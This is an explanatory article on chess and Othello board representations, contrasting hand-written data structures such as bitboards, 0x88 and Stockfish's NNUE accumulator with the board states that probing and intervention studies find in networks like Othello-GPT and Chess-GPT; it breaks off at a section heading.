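# Learned board representations in neural networks compared with the data structures of hand-written programs

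## How a chess program stores a position, and what a neural network stores

A board representation is the data structure a game-playing program uses to store the current position. A chess program uses it to generate moves, detect check and evaluate the position, so the programmer has to choose it early. Nobody designs such a structure for a neural network trained on the same game. The network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and training determines what those numbers represent. Since 2022, researchers have found that some of these networks store the position in a form that a simple procedure can recover, and that altering this stored position changes the moves the network predicts. Board games suit this research because the true position is always available, so researchers can check claims about a network's contents square by square.

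### What a chess position contains

A diagram of the pieces doesn't show everything the rules require. *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a UC Irvine course on game programming, separates visible information, the pieces on their squares, from invisible information, such as whose turn it is. The table lists both kinds. The rules come from the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), and the field names come from the source code of Stockfish, a leading open-source engine. The bit counts are for a simple encoding, not Stockfish's own.

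| Part of the position | Rule that depends on it | Bits | Stockfish's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces on their squares | every move | 256 | `board`, `byTypeBB`, `byColorBB` |
| Side to move | players alternate | 1 | `sideToMove` |
| Castling rights | no castling once the king or that rook has moved | 4 | `castlingRights` |
| En passant square | capture legal for one move only | 4 | `epSquare` |
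| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | draw on claim after 50 by each player, automatic after 75 | 8 | `rule50` |
| Earlier positions | draw on claim at the third occurrence, automatic at the fifth | varies | chain of `StateInfo` records |

A chess program must store some facts about a position but can compute others from the pieces. Castling, a joint move of king and rook, involves both kinds. The right to castle is lost permanently once the king moves, even if it later returns to its square. The positions of the pieces don't show that the king has moved, so the program must store a bit to record it. Castling is also unavailable while an enemy piece attacks a square the king must cross, but the program can compute that from the pieces. En passant, the capture of a pawn that has just advanced two squares as though it had advanced one, depends only on the previous move.

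To detect a repeated position, a chess program needs a record of earlier positions, which programs usually store separately from the current one. Under the FIDE rules, two positions count as the same only if the same player has the move, the same pieces stand on the same squares, and the possible moves are the same. Below, "board state" means the pieces on their squares, whose turn it is, and any special rights.

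### Arrays, 0x88 and bitboards

The simplest structure is an array with one entry per square, each holding a code for the piece there. Programmers call it a mailbox. In the Chessprogramming wiki's analogy, a square's number is the address of a post box that is empty or holds one piece. Each square has thirteen possible contents (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing), which four bits can encode. Stockfish numbers the white pieces 1 to 6 and the black pieces 9 to 14, so that one of the four bits gives the colour, as *Bitboard-Based Game Representation in Stockfish* (2026) explains. At four bits per square, the board takes 256 bits.

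With a mailbox, a program can find out what stands on a given square in one look-up. Finding all the white pawns is slower, since the program has to go through the squares one at a time. The program also has to detect moves that run off the edge of the board. If the squares are numbered from a1 = 0 to h8 = 63, one step to the right adds 1 and one step forward adds 8. But h4 is 31, and adding 1 gives 32, which is a5, on the other side of the board and one rank higher. The program can test for this at every step, or its author can surround the board with dummy squares that hold an "off the board" code.

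A program can also detect moves off the board by renumbering the squares. In the 0x88 scheme (the name is a hexadecimal number, 136 in decimal), a square's index is 16 times its rank plus its file, both counted from zero. The array has 128 entries, of which 64 are real squares. In binary, a valid index has the form 0rrr0fff, with three bits for the rank, three for the file, and two spare bits that are zero. A step off the side or the top sets a spare bit. For example, a step to the right from h4, index 0x37, gives 0x38, and the bitwise AND of 0x38 with 0x88 is 0x08. A nonzero result means the square does not exist, so the program can reject the move without reading the array.

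The Chessprogramming wiki's *0x88* describes a second use of the scheme. In the ordinary numbering, a difference of 7 between two square numbers can mean seven squares along a rank (a1 to h1) or one step along a diagonal (b1 to a2). In 0x88 these differences are 7 and 15. Each difference in 0x88 corresponds to one distance and direction, so a table of 240 entries can list which kinds of piece could attack from one square to another, instead of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries that the ordinary numbering takes. For a rook, bishop or queen, the program must still check that no piece stands in between. According to GNU's *Board data structure*, the engine Fruit adopted 0x88 because of these small tables.

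A bitboard turns the question round. Instead of listing squares and recording the piece on each, the program lists kinds of piece and records the squares of each in a 64-bit word, one bit per square. *Review of different board representations in computer chess*, by an engine author who had tried several layouts in turn, calls the arrays square-centric and bitboards piece-centric. Let a1 be bit 0, h1 bit 7 and h8 bit 63. Each pair of hexadecimal digits then covers one rank, starting with the first rank at the right-hand end. White's pawns, before and after the move e2-e4, are these words:

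```
start of the game     0x000000000000FF00
bits for e2 and e4    0x0000000010001000
after e2-e4           0x000000001000EF00
```

The program computes the third word as the exclusive or of the first two, which flips the first word's bits exactly where the second word has a 1. This turns off the bit for e2 and turns on the bit for e4.

Suppose Black replies e7-e5, and the program must find every one-square pawn advance White now has. The formula in the UC Irvine notes is `(wP << 8) & ~occupied`, which shifts the pawn word by eight places, moving each pawn one rank forward, and keeps only the empty squares. The shift gives 0x0000001000EF0000. Black's pawn occupies e5, so the mask removes that bit and leaves 0x0000000000EF0000, which represents a3, b3, c3, d3, f3, g3 and h3. The program has found all seven moves at once with two operations and a complement. A second shift, masked again with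 the empty squares and then with the fourth rank, gives the two-square advances, 0x00000000EF000000. This set excludes e4 because no pawn made the first step to e3.

Shifts can also go wrong at the edge of the board. Pawns capture diagonally, which is a shift of seven or nine places, and shifting a pawn on h2 by nine puts it on a4. To prevent this, the program uses another mask to clear the h-file before shifting by nine. Bits shifted past the top or bottom of the board fall out of the word.

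A mailbox is better than bitboards for looking up what stands on a given square. To find what is on e4, a program with twelve bitboards may have to test all twelve. The Chessprogramming wiki gives this as one reason to keep a mailbox as well, although the program must then update both. Stockfish's position record holds a 64-entry mailbox array alongside its bitboards, and the routine that moves a piece changes both.

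Twelve bitboards take 12 × 64 = 768 bits to store the same facts that the array stores in 256. The larger format is faster to use, but it allows contradictions. The bit for e4 can be set in both the white-pawn word and the black-queen word, whereas an array entry can hold only one code. Stockfish needs only eight words, or 512 bits, because it stores one word per kind of piece and one per colour, and finds the white pawns by taking the AND of the pawn word and the white word. For convenience, it also keeps a ninth word for all occupied squares.

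### What the programmer gets by design

In all these layouts, each field has a known address and a known meaning. Stockfish's source code, for example, shows which words to combine to find White's pawns. Every bit is exactly 0 or 1, no matter how many moves have been played. Writing a new value into one field, such as `rule50`, leaves the others unchanged, including those that store the pieces. Every routine works from the same copy, so the move generator and the evaluation always use the same square for the queen.

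The last two hold only because the code maintains them. Stockfish stores the pieces twice, and the copies agree because a few short routines make every change to both. Because the copies are independent, a faulty routine could alter one and not the other, and the source includes a consistency check, `pos_is_ok`, for debugging. A programmer can write such a check because the meaning of every field is fixed in advance.

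### Othello

Much of the evidence about networks comes from Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an 8-by-8 board that begins with two discs of each colour on the four central squares. Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs. The player then turns over all the discs caught this way, in every direction (United States Othello Association, *Tournament Rules*). Discs never move to another square. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn, the game ends when neither player can move, and the player with more discs wins.

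The board state consists of the discs, stored in two 64-bit bitboards, and whose turn it is, stored in one more bit, for a total of 129 bits.

Othello is useful here because a list of moves is very different from a board. In the sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, Black opens on C4 and White answers on C3. The disc on D4 starts white, turns black with the first move and turns white again with the second, yet neither move names D4. The list shows which squares are occupied, since every square played stays filled, but the colour of a disc depends on the order of the moves and on everything around it.

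### Activation vectors, directions, probes and interventions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in numbers and computes new ones using weights, which are constants set by training. An activation vector is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer for one position in its input. If the network reads games as lists of moves, each position in the input is one move.

Most of the networks discussed below are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer holds one vector for each item of its input sequence, and each layer changes these vectors in two steps. An attention block brings in information from the vectors of other items (earlier ones only, in a network that predicts the next move), and a feed-forward block then processes each vector by itself. Neither block overwrites anything. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out in a survey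 of the field, each adds its output to what is already there:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + h_{\text{attn}}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + h_{\text{ffn}}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Each transformer layer adds the outputs of its two blocks, $h_{\text{attn}}$ and $h_{\text{ffn}}$, to the vector $x$ that enters the layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. A chess program can overwrite an old value, but a transformer layer can only cancel one by adding its opposite.

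No entry in such a vector has an assigned meaning, so facts are usually thought to lie along directions. A direction is a fixed vector $d$, and the dot product $x \cdot d$ measures how far the activation vector $x$ extends along it. For example, if $x = (3, 1)$ and $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, the reading is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding $2d$ to $x$ gives $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the reading by 2, to 4.6. Both entries change, and neither alone holds the fact. If a second fact lies along $(1, 0)$, its reading also changes, from 3 to 4.2, because the two directions are not at right angles. A programmer can keep facts independent by storing them in separate fields, but here independence depends on the angles between directions.

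The evidence for directions is older than transformers. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) traces it to regularities in word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software assigned to words. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) cites a large body of such findings in language models. Whether a given network stores a given fact as a direction still has to be tested by experiment.

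The standard tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen fact from the activation vectors while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers in language processing developed probes to look for grammatical structure, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and others then used them to follow how information changes from layer to layer. For an Othello square, the probe has three weight vectors, one each for "empty", "disc of the player to move" and "disc of the opponent". It takes the dot product of each with the activation vector, adds a constant, and picks the highest score. The researcher fits the probe on games whose boards are known and measures its accuracy on games held back, and the fact is decodable if the probe succeeds.

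*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that an accurate probe may pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network uses that information, whereas a chess program's source code shows which routines read a field.

Researchers test whether a fact represented in a network is editable by changing an activation vector, letting the remaining layers run, and observing the output. If the network then behaves as though the fact had changed, the fact is editable. The result can depend on which layer they change. *MetaOthello* (2026) tested an eight-layer transformer trained on more than one variant of Othello, using a rotation meant to convert the residual stream from one variant's coordinates to another's. When the rotation was applied at any of layers 1 to 7, predictions for the second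 variant were close to the baseline throughout the game. When it was applied at layer 8, it worked for the first prediction, but later predictions got steadily worse as the game went on. No layers remained to recompute anything, so the rotation could only relabel an output that the network had already computed for the wrong variant.

Interventions can also help show whether a network keeps one copy of the board or several. A linear probe that chooses among three states for a square relies on only two directions in the activations, because its choice depends on the differences between three scores, and only two of those differences are independent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) trained such probes on one layer of an Othello network and got 99.4% accuracy. It then set the activations to zero along each probe's two directions and trained new probes, which scored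 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. This is good evidence that the layer holds no second copy that a linear probe could read, but there could still be a copy in another form or at another layer.

### Networks that receive the board and networks that receive only moves

Some networks get the position as input. Stockfish's evaluation network and the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, both start from a human-designed encoding of the pieces. Finding the board in their early layers is therefore unsurprising, and the interesting question is what they compute from it.

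Other networks get only a list of moves. The best known is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict the next legal move. The version studied in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and 61 possible input symbols, one for each of the 60 playable squares and one for a pass. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) stresses that nobody gave the network the rules or any indication that a board exists. Still, the moves played so far determine a single correct 8-by-8 board, which a researcher can compute and compare with what a probe finds. At 32 bits per number, one vector takes 16,384 bits, so it has room for the 129 bits that an Othello position needs, but it must also carry whatever else the network uses to predict the move.

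The source code of a hand-written program shows where each fact is stored and which routine changes it. For a network, researchers have to determine by experiment whether each square has its own directions and whether squares share any structure. They also have to find out how the network updates the board when its layers can only add to the activation vector, and which derived facts, such as threats or legal moves, it computes from the board and which it obtains another way. They need to test how exact the stored board is, because readings along a direction are continuous values such as 2.6 rather than bits, and an average accuracy of 99% per square may still leave many whole boards wrong. The most demanding task is to translate between the two formats. A dictionary that turns activation vectors into bitboards may fit every recorded game and still fail if flipping a disc in the bitboard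 and making the matching change in the vector lead to different legal moves.

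## Networks that are given the board as input

In the strongest chess programs that use neural networks, hand-written code stores the position, applies each move to it and converts the result into numbers for the network, so the network doesn't have to learn to track the position. The learned computation starts at the first layer, which takes those numbers as input.

### AlphaZero's planes

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. For each position, its network produces a probability for every move and an estimate of the game's result. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the chess input as a stack of 119 planes, each an 8-by-8 grid with one number per square. Twelve of them show the current pieces, one plane for each kind of piece on each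 side. After 1. e4 e5, with White to move, the plane for the player's own pawns is:

```
8   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
7   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
6   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
5   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
4   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0
3   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
2   1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
1   0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
    a b c d e f g h
```

The input is the bitboard 0x000000001000EF00 with each bit written as a separate number. The network multiplies these 64 numbers by learned weights and adds the results, whereas a hand-written program would shift the bitboard as a single word.

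The planes separate the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's, rather than White's from Black's. Here, a programmer chose this mine/yours encoding. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the program also flips the board horizontally and vertically when Black is to move, so the player's own pawns always advance in the same direction.

Some facts about a chess position, such as castling rights and counters, don't belong to any one square. AlphaZero's program copies each of them to all 64 squares of a plane, with castling rights written as all ones or all zeros. This suits AlphaZero's convolutional network, in which each layer computes a square's new numbers from that square and its neighbours. A fact stored in one corner would need several layers to reach the opposite corner. *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023) describes a 39-plane version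 of the input that scales its counters to between -1 and 1.

The table counts AlphaZero's planes by type, next to the input of Leela, the open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

| Input | AlphaZero | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, in the current position and the seven before it | 96 | 96 |
| Repetition of those positions | 16 | 8 |
| Castling rights | 4 | 4 |
| Colour of the player to move | 1 | 1 |
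| Moves since the last capture or pawn move | 1 | 1 |
| Total moves played | 1 | none |
| Constant 0 and constant 1 | none | 2 |
| Total | 119 | 112 |

Neither column includes the en passant square. A network can infer it by comparing the two most recent positions, which show whether a pawn has just advanced two squares. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* also describes a 21-plane input without the earlier positions, which therefore contains no en passant information.

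Hand-written code also handles the rules after the network has run. AlphaZero's move output has 8 × 8 × 73 = 4,672 entries, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero, so it plays only legal moves. When the search looks ahead, the program computes each new position from the rules and encodes it for the network, so the network never has to update a board.

### One vector per square

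Leela's input is a block of 112 × 8 × 8 numbers. *Load models and encode inputs*, from the documentation of lczerolens, a library for studying such networks, shows this shape for two sample positions. A convolutional network processes the block as 112 planes. A transformer can divide the same block by square, into 64 vectors of 112 numbers each. The planes are bitboards, so dividing them by square gives a mailbox. Twelve numbers in each vector encode the square's current contents, with a single 1 for the piece there or all zeros for an empty square.

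*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer of this kind and its use in Leela. The 191-million-parameter version, Leela-CF, turns each square's 112 input numbers into a vector of 1,024 numbers, which its 15 layers then modify. The result is like a mailbox whose entries are learned vectors instead of codes that a person wrote. Each vector still belongs to a fixed square, such as e4, but it also contains information that attention brings in from the other squares.

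Attention computes a score for each pair of squares from their vectors alone, so a transformer needs an added encoding of their positions. Encodings borrowed from language models use distance along a line of text, which fits a chessboard badly. Monroe and colleagues point to an earlier chess transformer in which such an encoding weakened attention most between opposite corners, although a bishop or queen can move between them in one turn.

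Chessformer's remedy is Geometric Attention Bias (GAB), which adds a second term to the score for squares $i$ and $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + B_{ij}, \qquad B = \sum_t c_t T_t$$

The first term is ordinary attention, where the network computes $q_i$ and $k_j$, each of length $d$, from the two squares' vectors. Each $T_t$ is a learned 64-by-64 table with one entry for every pair of squares. The network compresses the whole position into a short vector and uses it to compute a separate set of coefficients $c_t$ for each attention head (one of several attention computations that a layer runs in parallel). The 0x88 attack table also relates pairs of squares, but its contents are fixed, while GAB's mixture changes with the position. In one head of Leela-CF, the mixture covered many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement late.

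Monroe and colleagues compared the rows of scores that each term gives to a square, using 30,000 positions from human games and MAIA-3, a Chessformer trained to predict human moves. For the same square in different positions, the average correlation between rows was 0.770 for GAB and 0.230 for ordinary attention. For different squares in the same position, it was 0.005 for GAB and 0.816 for ordinary attention. GAB's scores therefore depend mostly on the square, and ordinary attention's mostly on the position.

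Leela-CF also played an older convolutional network of similar size in three matches of 2,000 games, with both networks using Leela's full search and a different time limit in each match. The transformer was stronger by 105 to 112 Elo points. In the match with the largest margin it scored 65.6%, with 846 wins, 931 draws and 223 losses. These matches don't isolate the effect of GAB, because the two networks differ in their whole design.

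In a smaller but closer comparison, without search, Monroe and colleagues trained transformers of about 4 million parameters that differed in how they encoded position. GAB beat a plain learned label for each square by 83 ± 18 Elo points. A GAB network with only 2.5 million parameters roughly equalled the larger network with plain labels, so the slightly larger size of the main GAB network doesn't explain its advantage. Initial experiments found no effect from the 16 inputs per square that don't describe pieces, including castling rights. Those rights may seldom change which move is best.

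Because each square has its own vector, a researcher can trace a feature (a component of the activations that responds to one describable thing) to a particular square. Monroe and colleagues looked for features in two middle layers of an earlier version of MAIA-3. They used a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of feed-forward blocks using a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of the features corresponded to tactics such as forks and pins, and responded most strongly at the squares involved. The researchers could interpret others only once they knew which square had activated them.

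Monroe and colleagues call these results preliminary. The labels come only from inspecting the positions where each feature is strongest. A feature's square shows only where the network holds the information. For example, a feature at e4 may respond to a pin that depends on pieces on e1 and e8.

### Stockfish's accumulator

Stockfish searches far more positions than Leela, so its network has to use much less computation per position. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* gives speeds of about 50 million positions per second for Stockfish with its first network and 40,000 for Leela. Stockfish uses an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design first used in shogi. Two successive positions in a search differ by one move, so the program updates the first layer's result instead of recomputing it.

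The first version, from 2020, describes the position twice, once from the point of view of each king. Each input stands for the king's square combined with the kind and square of another piece, such as "my king on e1, my knight on g1". The ten kinds of piece other than kings give 640 piece-and-square pairs, and an unused entry left over from shogi makes 641. With 64 king squares, each side has 64 × 641 = 41,024 possible inputs. At most 30 of these are on at once, because a position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

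Hand-written code finds which inputs are on. For each one, the network has a column of 256 learned integers. The program adds up these columns and a fixed column of learned constants, $b$:

$$a = b + \sum_{f\ \text{on}} w_f$$

The two sums, one per king, form the accumulator. If White's king is on e1 and a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program updates White's half as follows:

$$a' = a - w_{\text{e1, knight g1}} + w_{\text{e1, knight f3}}$$

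For example, if each column had three numbers instead of 256, and $a$ were (20, 31, -6), the g1 column (4, -2, 7) and the f3 column (9, 1, 5), then subtracting the g1 column and adding the f3 column would give (25, 34, -8). The program makes the matching change in Black's half. For a capture, it also subtracts the captured piece's column. A king move changes every input in that king's half, so the program must recompute that half from scratch. The arithmetic uses integers, so the updated sum exactly equals a freshly computed one, however many moves the search has made and taken back.

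The rest of the network is small. It limits each number to the range 0 to 127, turning the example into (25, 34, 0). The half for the player whose turn it is comes first, so the order of the halves encodes whose turn it is. Two layers of 32 numbers each then produce a single score for the position. The input leaves out castling rights and en passant, and Stockfish accounts for the 50-move rule outside the network. cp4space explains that the network can do without these facts because it only gives approximate scores to positions at the end of a deep search.

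Each column $w_f$ is a direction in the sense used for transformers, since turning on the corresponding input moves the accumulator in that direction. The program can look up the direction in a table of weights. It also has the exact old value to subtract, because the hand-written board records where the knight stood. A transformer that receives only moves has to infer from them what to cancel.

### Zobrist hashing

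Chess programs used this kind of update long before NNUE. During a search, a program often reaches the same position by different orders of moves, and it saves time by looking up the earlier result. For this it needs a short key for each position. In Zobrist hashing, the program generates a random number, usually of 64 bits, for each kind of piece on each square, and others for the side to move, castling rights and en passant. The key is the exclusive or (XOR) of the numbers that apply. When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program updates the key with three XORs:

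```
new key = old key  XOR  r(white knight, g1)
                   XOR  r(white knight, f3)
                   XOR  r(black to move)
```

XOR undoes itself, so the first operation removes the knight from g1 and the second puts it on f3. Like the accumulator, the key combines table entries that hand-written code selects. The work of updating either one after an ordinary move doesn't depend on how many pieces are on the board, and the order in which the pieces reached their squares doesn't affect the result.

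The numbers in Zobrist's table are random, so a key is useful only for testing whether two positions are the same. Moving a pawn one square changes about half the bits of the key on average, whether the move matters or not. Training sets the columns of NNUE's table so that the later layers can compute a score from their sum. Inputs with similar effects on the score can have similar columns, and positions with nearly equal accumulators get similar scores. The Zobrist key doesn't indicate how good a position is, but it does reflect castling rights and en passant, which the 2020 network's input leaves out. Stockfish keeps its ordinary board and computes both the key and the accumulator from it.

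### Chess knowledge in Stockfish's inputs

Stockfish kept its older, hand-written evaluation function when it added the network in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes that function as a calculation from chess concepts chosen by experts, and contrasts it with a network that uses "basic inputs". The developers removed the hand-written function in Stockfish 16.1, released in February 2024.

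The inputs have become less basic since then. Stockfish 14 included the kings among the pieces in each combination, giving 11 × 64 × 64 = 45,056 inputs per side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. In November 2025 the developers added inputs for threats, which represent pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square of the second (developers' summary, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949*, 2025). One test measured a gain of about 14 Elo points. The change reached users in Stockfish 18.

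The developers have kept revising the list by hand. They removed threats against kings in February 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026) and added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns in April (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). Stockfish 19 drops redundant threat inputs and adds new ones for pairs of pawns. The developers again choose some of the chess concepts that go into the evaluation, although they no longer write the formula that turns those concepts into a score.

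### What these networks can and cannot show

Which findings about a network are informative depends on what its input contains. Leela's input already records whether a white pawn is on e4, so a probe could find the pawn in the first layer of an untrained network. Random weights that turn 112 numbers into 1,024 would almost certainly preserve all the original information, and a linear probe could recover it. Researchers can control for this by training the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network.

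The meaning of a probe result depends on the network's input. If a probe detects that a knight is under attack, Leela may have learned to compute this, since its input lists pieces but not attacks. Stockfish 18 may only be carrying the information forward, since its input includes threats. Studying either network cannot show whether training on moves alone would produce a board representation, or how a network would keep one up to date, because a hand-written program builds and updates the board for both.

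## How a network trained only on moves represents the board

Othello-GPT receives a list of moves and no board. If a probe recovers the board from its activations, either the network or the probe has computed the board from the moves, so researchers have had to determine which. The work grew out of a 2021 result in chess, when Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of moves and found that the models mostly predicted legal ones. This suggested that the models tracked the position, but the study didn't examine what form the position took inside them. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) examined this for Othello.

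### The first Othello-GPT experiments

Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They checked whether each copy's most probable next move was legal in games held back from training. The copy trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship copy did so 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for a network with random weights. To test for memorisation, they trained a further copy on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

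For each square, the researchers trained probes to choose between black, white and empty. Linear probes did poorly, getting 20.4% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. They then tried nonlinear probes, which have two layers of weights and set negative numbers to zero in between, so they can respond to combinations of facts that a single weighted sum can't express. The nonlinear probes' error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer, but never below 25.4% on the untrained network.

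Li and colleagues also changed the board inside the network. Suppose the disc on E6 is white and they want the network to treat it as black. They kept the probe's weights fixed and calculated how each of the 512 numbers in the activation vector $x$ affected the mismatch $L$ between the probe's answer and the board they wanted. They then moved every number a small step in the direction that reduced the mismatch, and repeated this:

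$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They made such changes at the latest move in the list, in the fourth layer and every later one, because otherwise a later layer can restore the original disc.

Each edit was scored by comparing the network's $N$ most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, where $N$ is the number of those legal moves. Every legal move missing from the network's list and every illegal move in it counted as an error. Scored against the edited board, the network's predictions contained 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. In a second set of 1,000 cases, which used positions that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised suitable replies to these positions, because they never occur in its training data.

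The researchers used the same edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the predicted move dropped. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which legal moves strong players prefer.

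These results were good evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board and uses it. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way", but work the following year overturned this conclusion.

### Mine and yours

Neel Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, traced the failure of the linear probes to their labels. He had noticed a neuron that responded on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. These two colour patterns are the same pattern when discs are labelled relative to the player to move, with an opponent's disc on D1 and the player's own on E2.

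Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested this idea in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They relabelled each disc as the current player's ("mine") or the opponent's ("yours") and trained new linear probes. The table gives each group's best accuracy per square at any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
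|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

A small calculation shows why the labels matter so much to a linear probe. Suppose the network stores one number for an occupied square, +1 for "mine" and -1 for "yours", and another number for the turn, +1 for Black and -1 for White. There are four cases:

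| Player to move | Disc | Mine or yours | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | +1 | +1 |
| Black | white | -1 | +1 |
| White | black | -1 | -1 |
| White | white | +1 | -1 |

The disc is black when the two numbers, $x$ and $y$, have the same sign. A linear probe computes a score $ax + by + c$. Its scores for the two black cases add up to $2c$, and so do its scores for the two white cases, so no choice of weights can make both black scores positive and both white scores negative. A nonlinear probe can separate the cases because it can compute the exclusive or of the two facts. Nanda guesses that the original nonlinear probes had learned to do this. He found supporting evidence when he trained a linear probe only on positions with the same player to move. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, and it worked reasonably well on the remaining positions once he reversed its answers.

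The mine/yours encoding suits a network that predicts moves for both players. Othello's rules are the same for both colours, so if every disc changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's. With mine/yours labels, a network can use the same weights to find legal moves for either player. With black/white labels, it would need two versions of the rule or an extra step to swap the colours. Othello-GPT learned the same relative encoding that AlphaZero's programmers chose by hand.

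The drawback of relative labels is that every disc's label changes after each move. An Othello program with one bitboard for each player's discs can update them all by swapping the two bitboards. Othello-GPT has a separate activation vector for each move in the list, so it can compute the labels in each vector from the point of view of whoever moves next. Nanda and colleagues found that some of its attention heads attend only to one player's moves, either those of the player to move or those of the opponent. This suggests that the network itself uses relative labels, rather than the probes imposing them.

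Edits also became simpler, with no need for gradient descent. Nanda and colleagues turned an opponent's disc into the player's own by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method. They removed a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of 0.02 errors compared with 0.11. However, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) changed the linear board one layer at a time and found an effect on the predicted move only at certain layers.

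Whether a representation counts as linear depends on the labels a researcher chooses. Nanda and colleagues describe the first set of labels as "projecting our preconceptions" and give a comparison from physics. If a neuron held the squared distance between two objects, a researcher looking for distance would call the representation nonlinear, but one looking for squared distance, which gravity depends on, would call it linear.

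### Chess and general language models

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended this research to chess with a network called Chess-GPT. The network reads games one character at a time in standard notation, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`, and predicts the next character. The notation usually gives a knight's destination but not its starting square, so a program must track the knights to know which one moved. In the post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that linear probes recovered both the board and an estimate of the players' skill from the network's activations. The best version played at about 1500 Elo, roughly the level of an average club player.

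A network trained on chess games might memorise them, because strong players repeat the same openings. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games that the network had played. By the tenth turn (20 moves in all), none of them matched any game in the training data.

The chess results suggest that the advantage of mine/yours labels depends partly on the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained linear probes on chess networks with absolute white/black labels, and reached accuracies comparable to Karvonen's and sometimes higher. It trained some probes together with the network, which may make the network represent the board in terms of the probe's labels, but it trained others only after the network was finished. A likely reason for the difference is that chess is less symmetrical than Othello.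 White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down, so swapping the colours of all the pieces doesn't turn White's legal moves into Black's unless the board is turned round as well. AlphaZero's input code turns the board round, but a network trained on ordinary notation has to work with fixed squares.

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT were trained only on games, whereas chess is a small part of the training text of general language models. In *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling*, Modenbach (2026) looked for a board representation in two general models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct, without training either further. He gave each model the moves of a game and trained 737 linear probes on one of its middle layers. Each probe predicts the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move has a knight on f3.

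A given piece is rarely on a given square, so a probe could score well by always outputting "no". To avoid this, Modenbach generated many random legal games and selected a subset with roughly as many "yes" as "no" cases for every probe. Accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 100% on the Qwen model, with a median of 96.6%, and from 76.0% to 98.9% on the Mistral model, with a median of 88.7%.

These figures aren't comparable with the 99.6% for Othello, because that probe chooses among three labels for each square on ordinary, unbalanced positions. They are also well short of what a program needs to play by the rules, since a board with even a few pieces wrong gives the wrong legal moves. But they are far above the 50% expected from guessing, so general language models contain a good deal of information about where the pieces are.

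### 192 directions in 512 numbers

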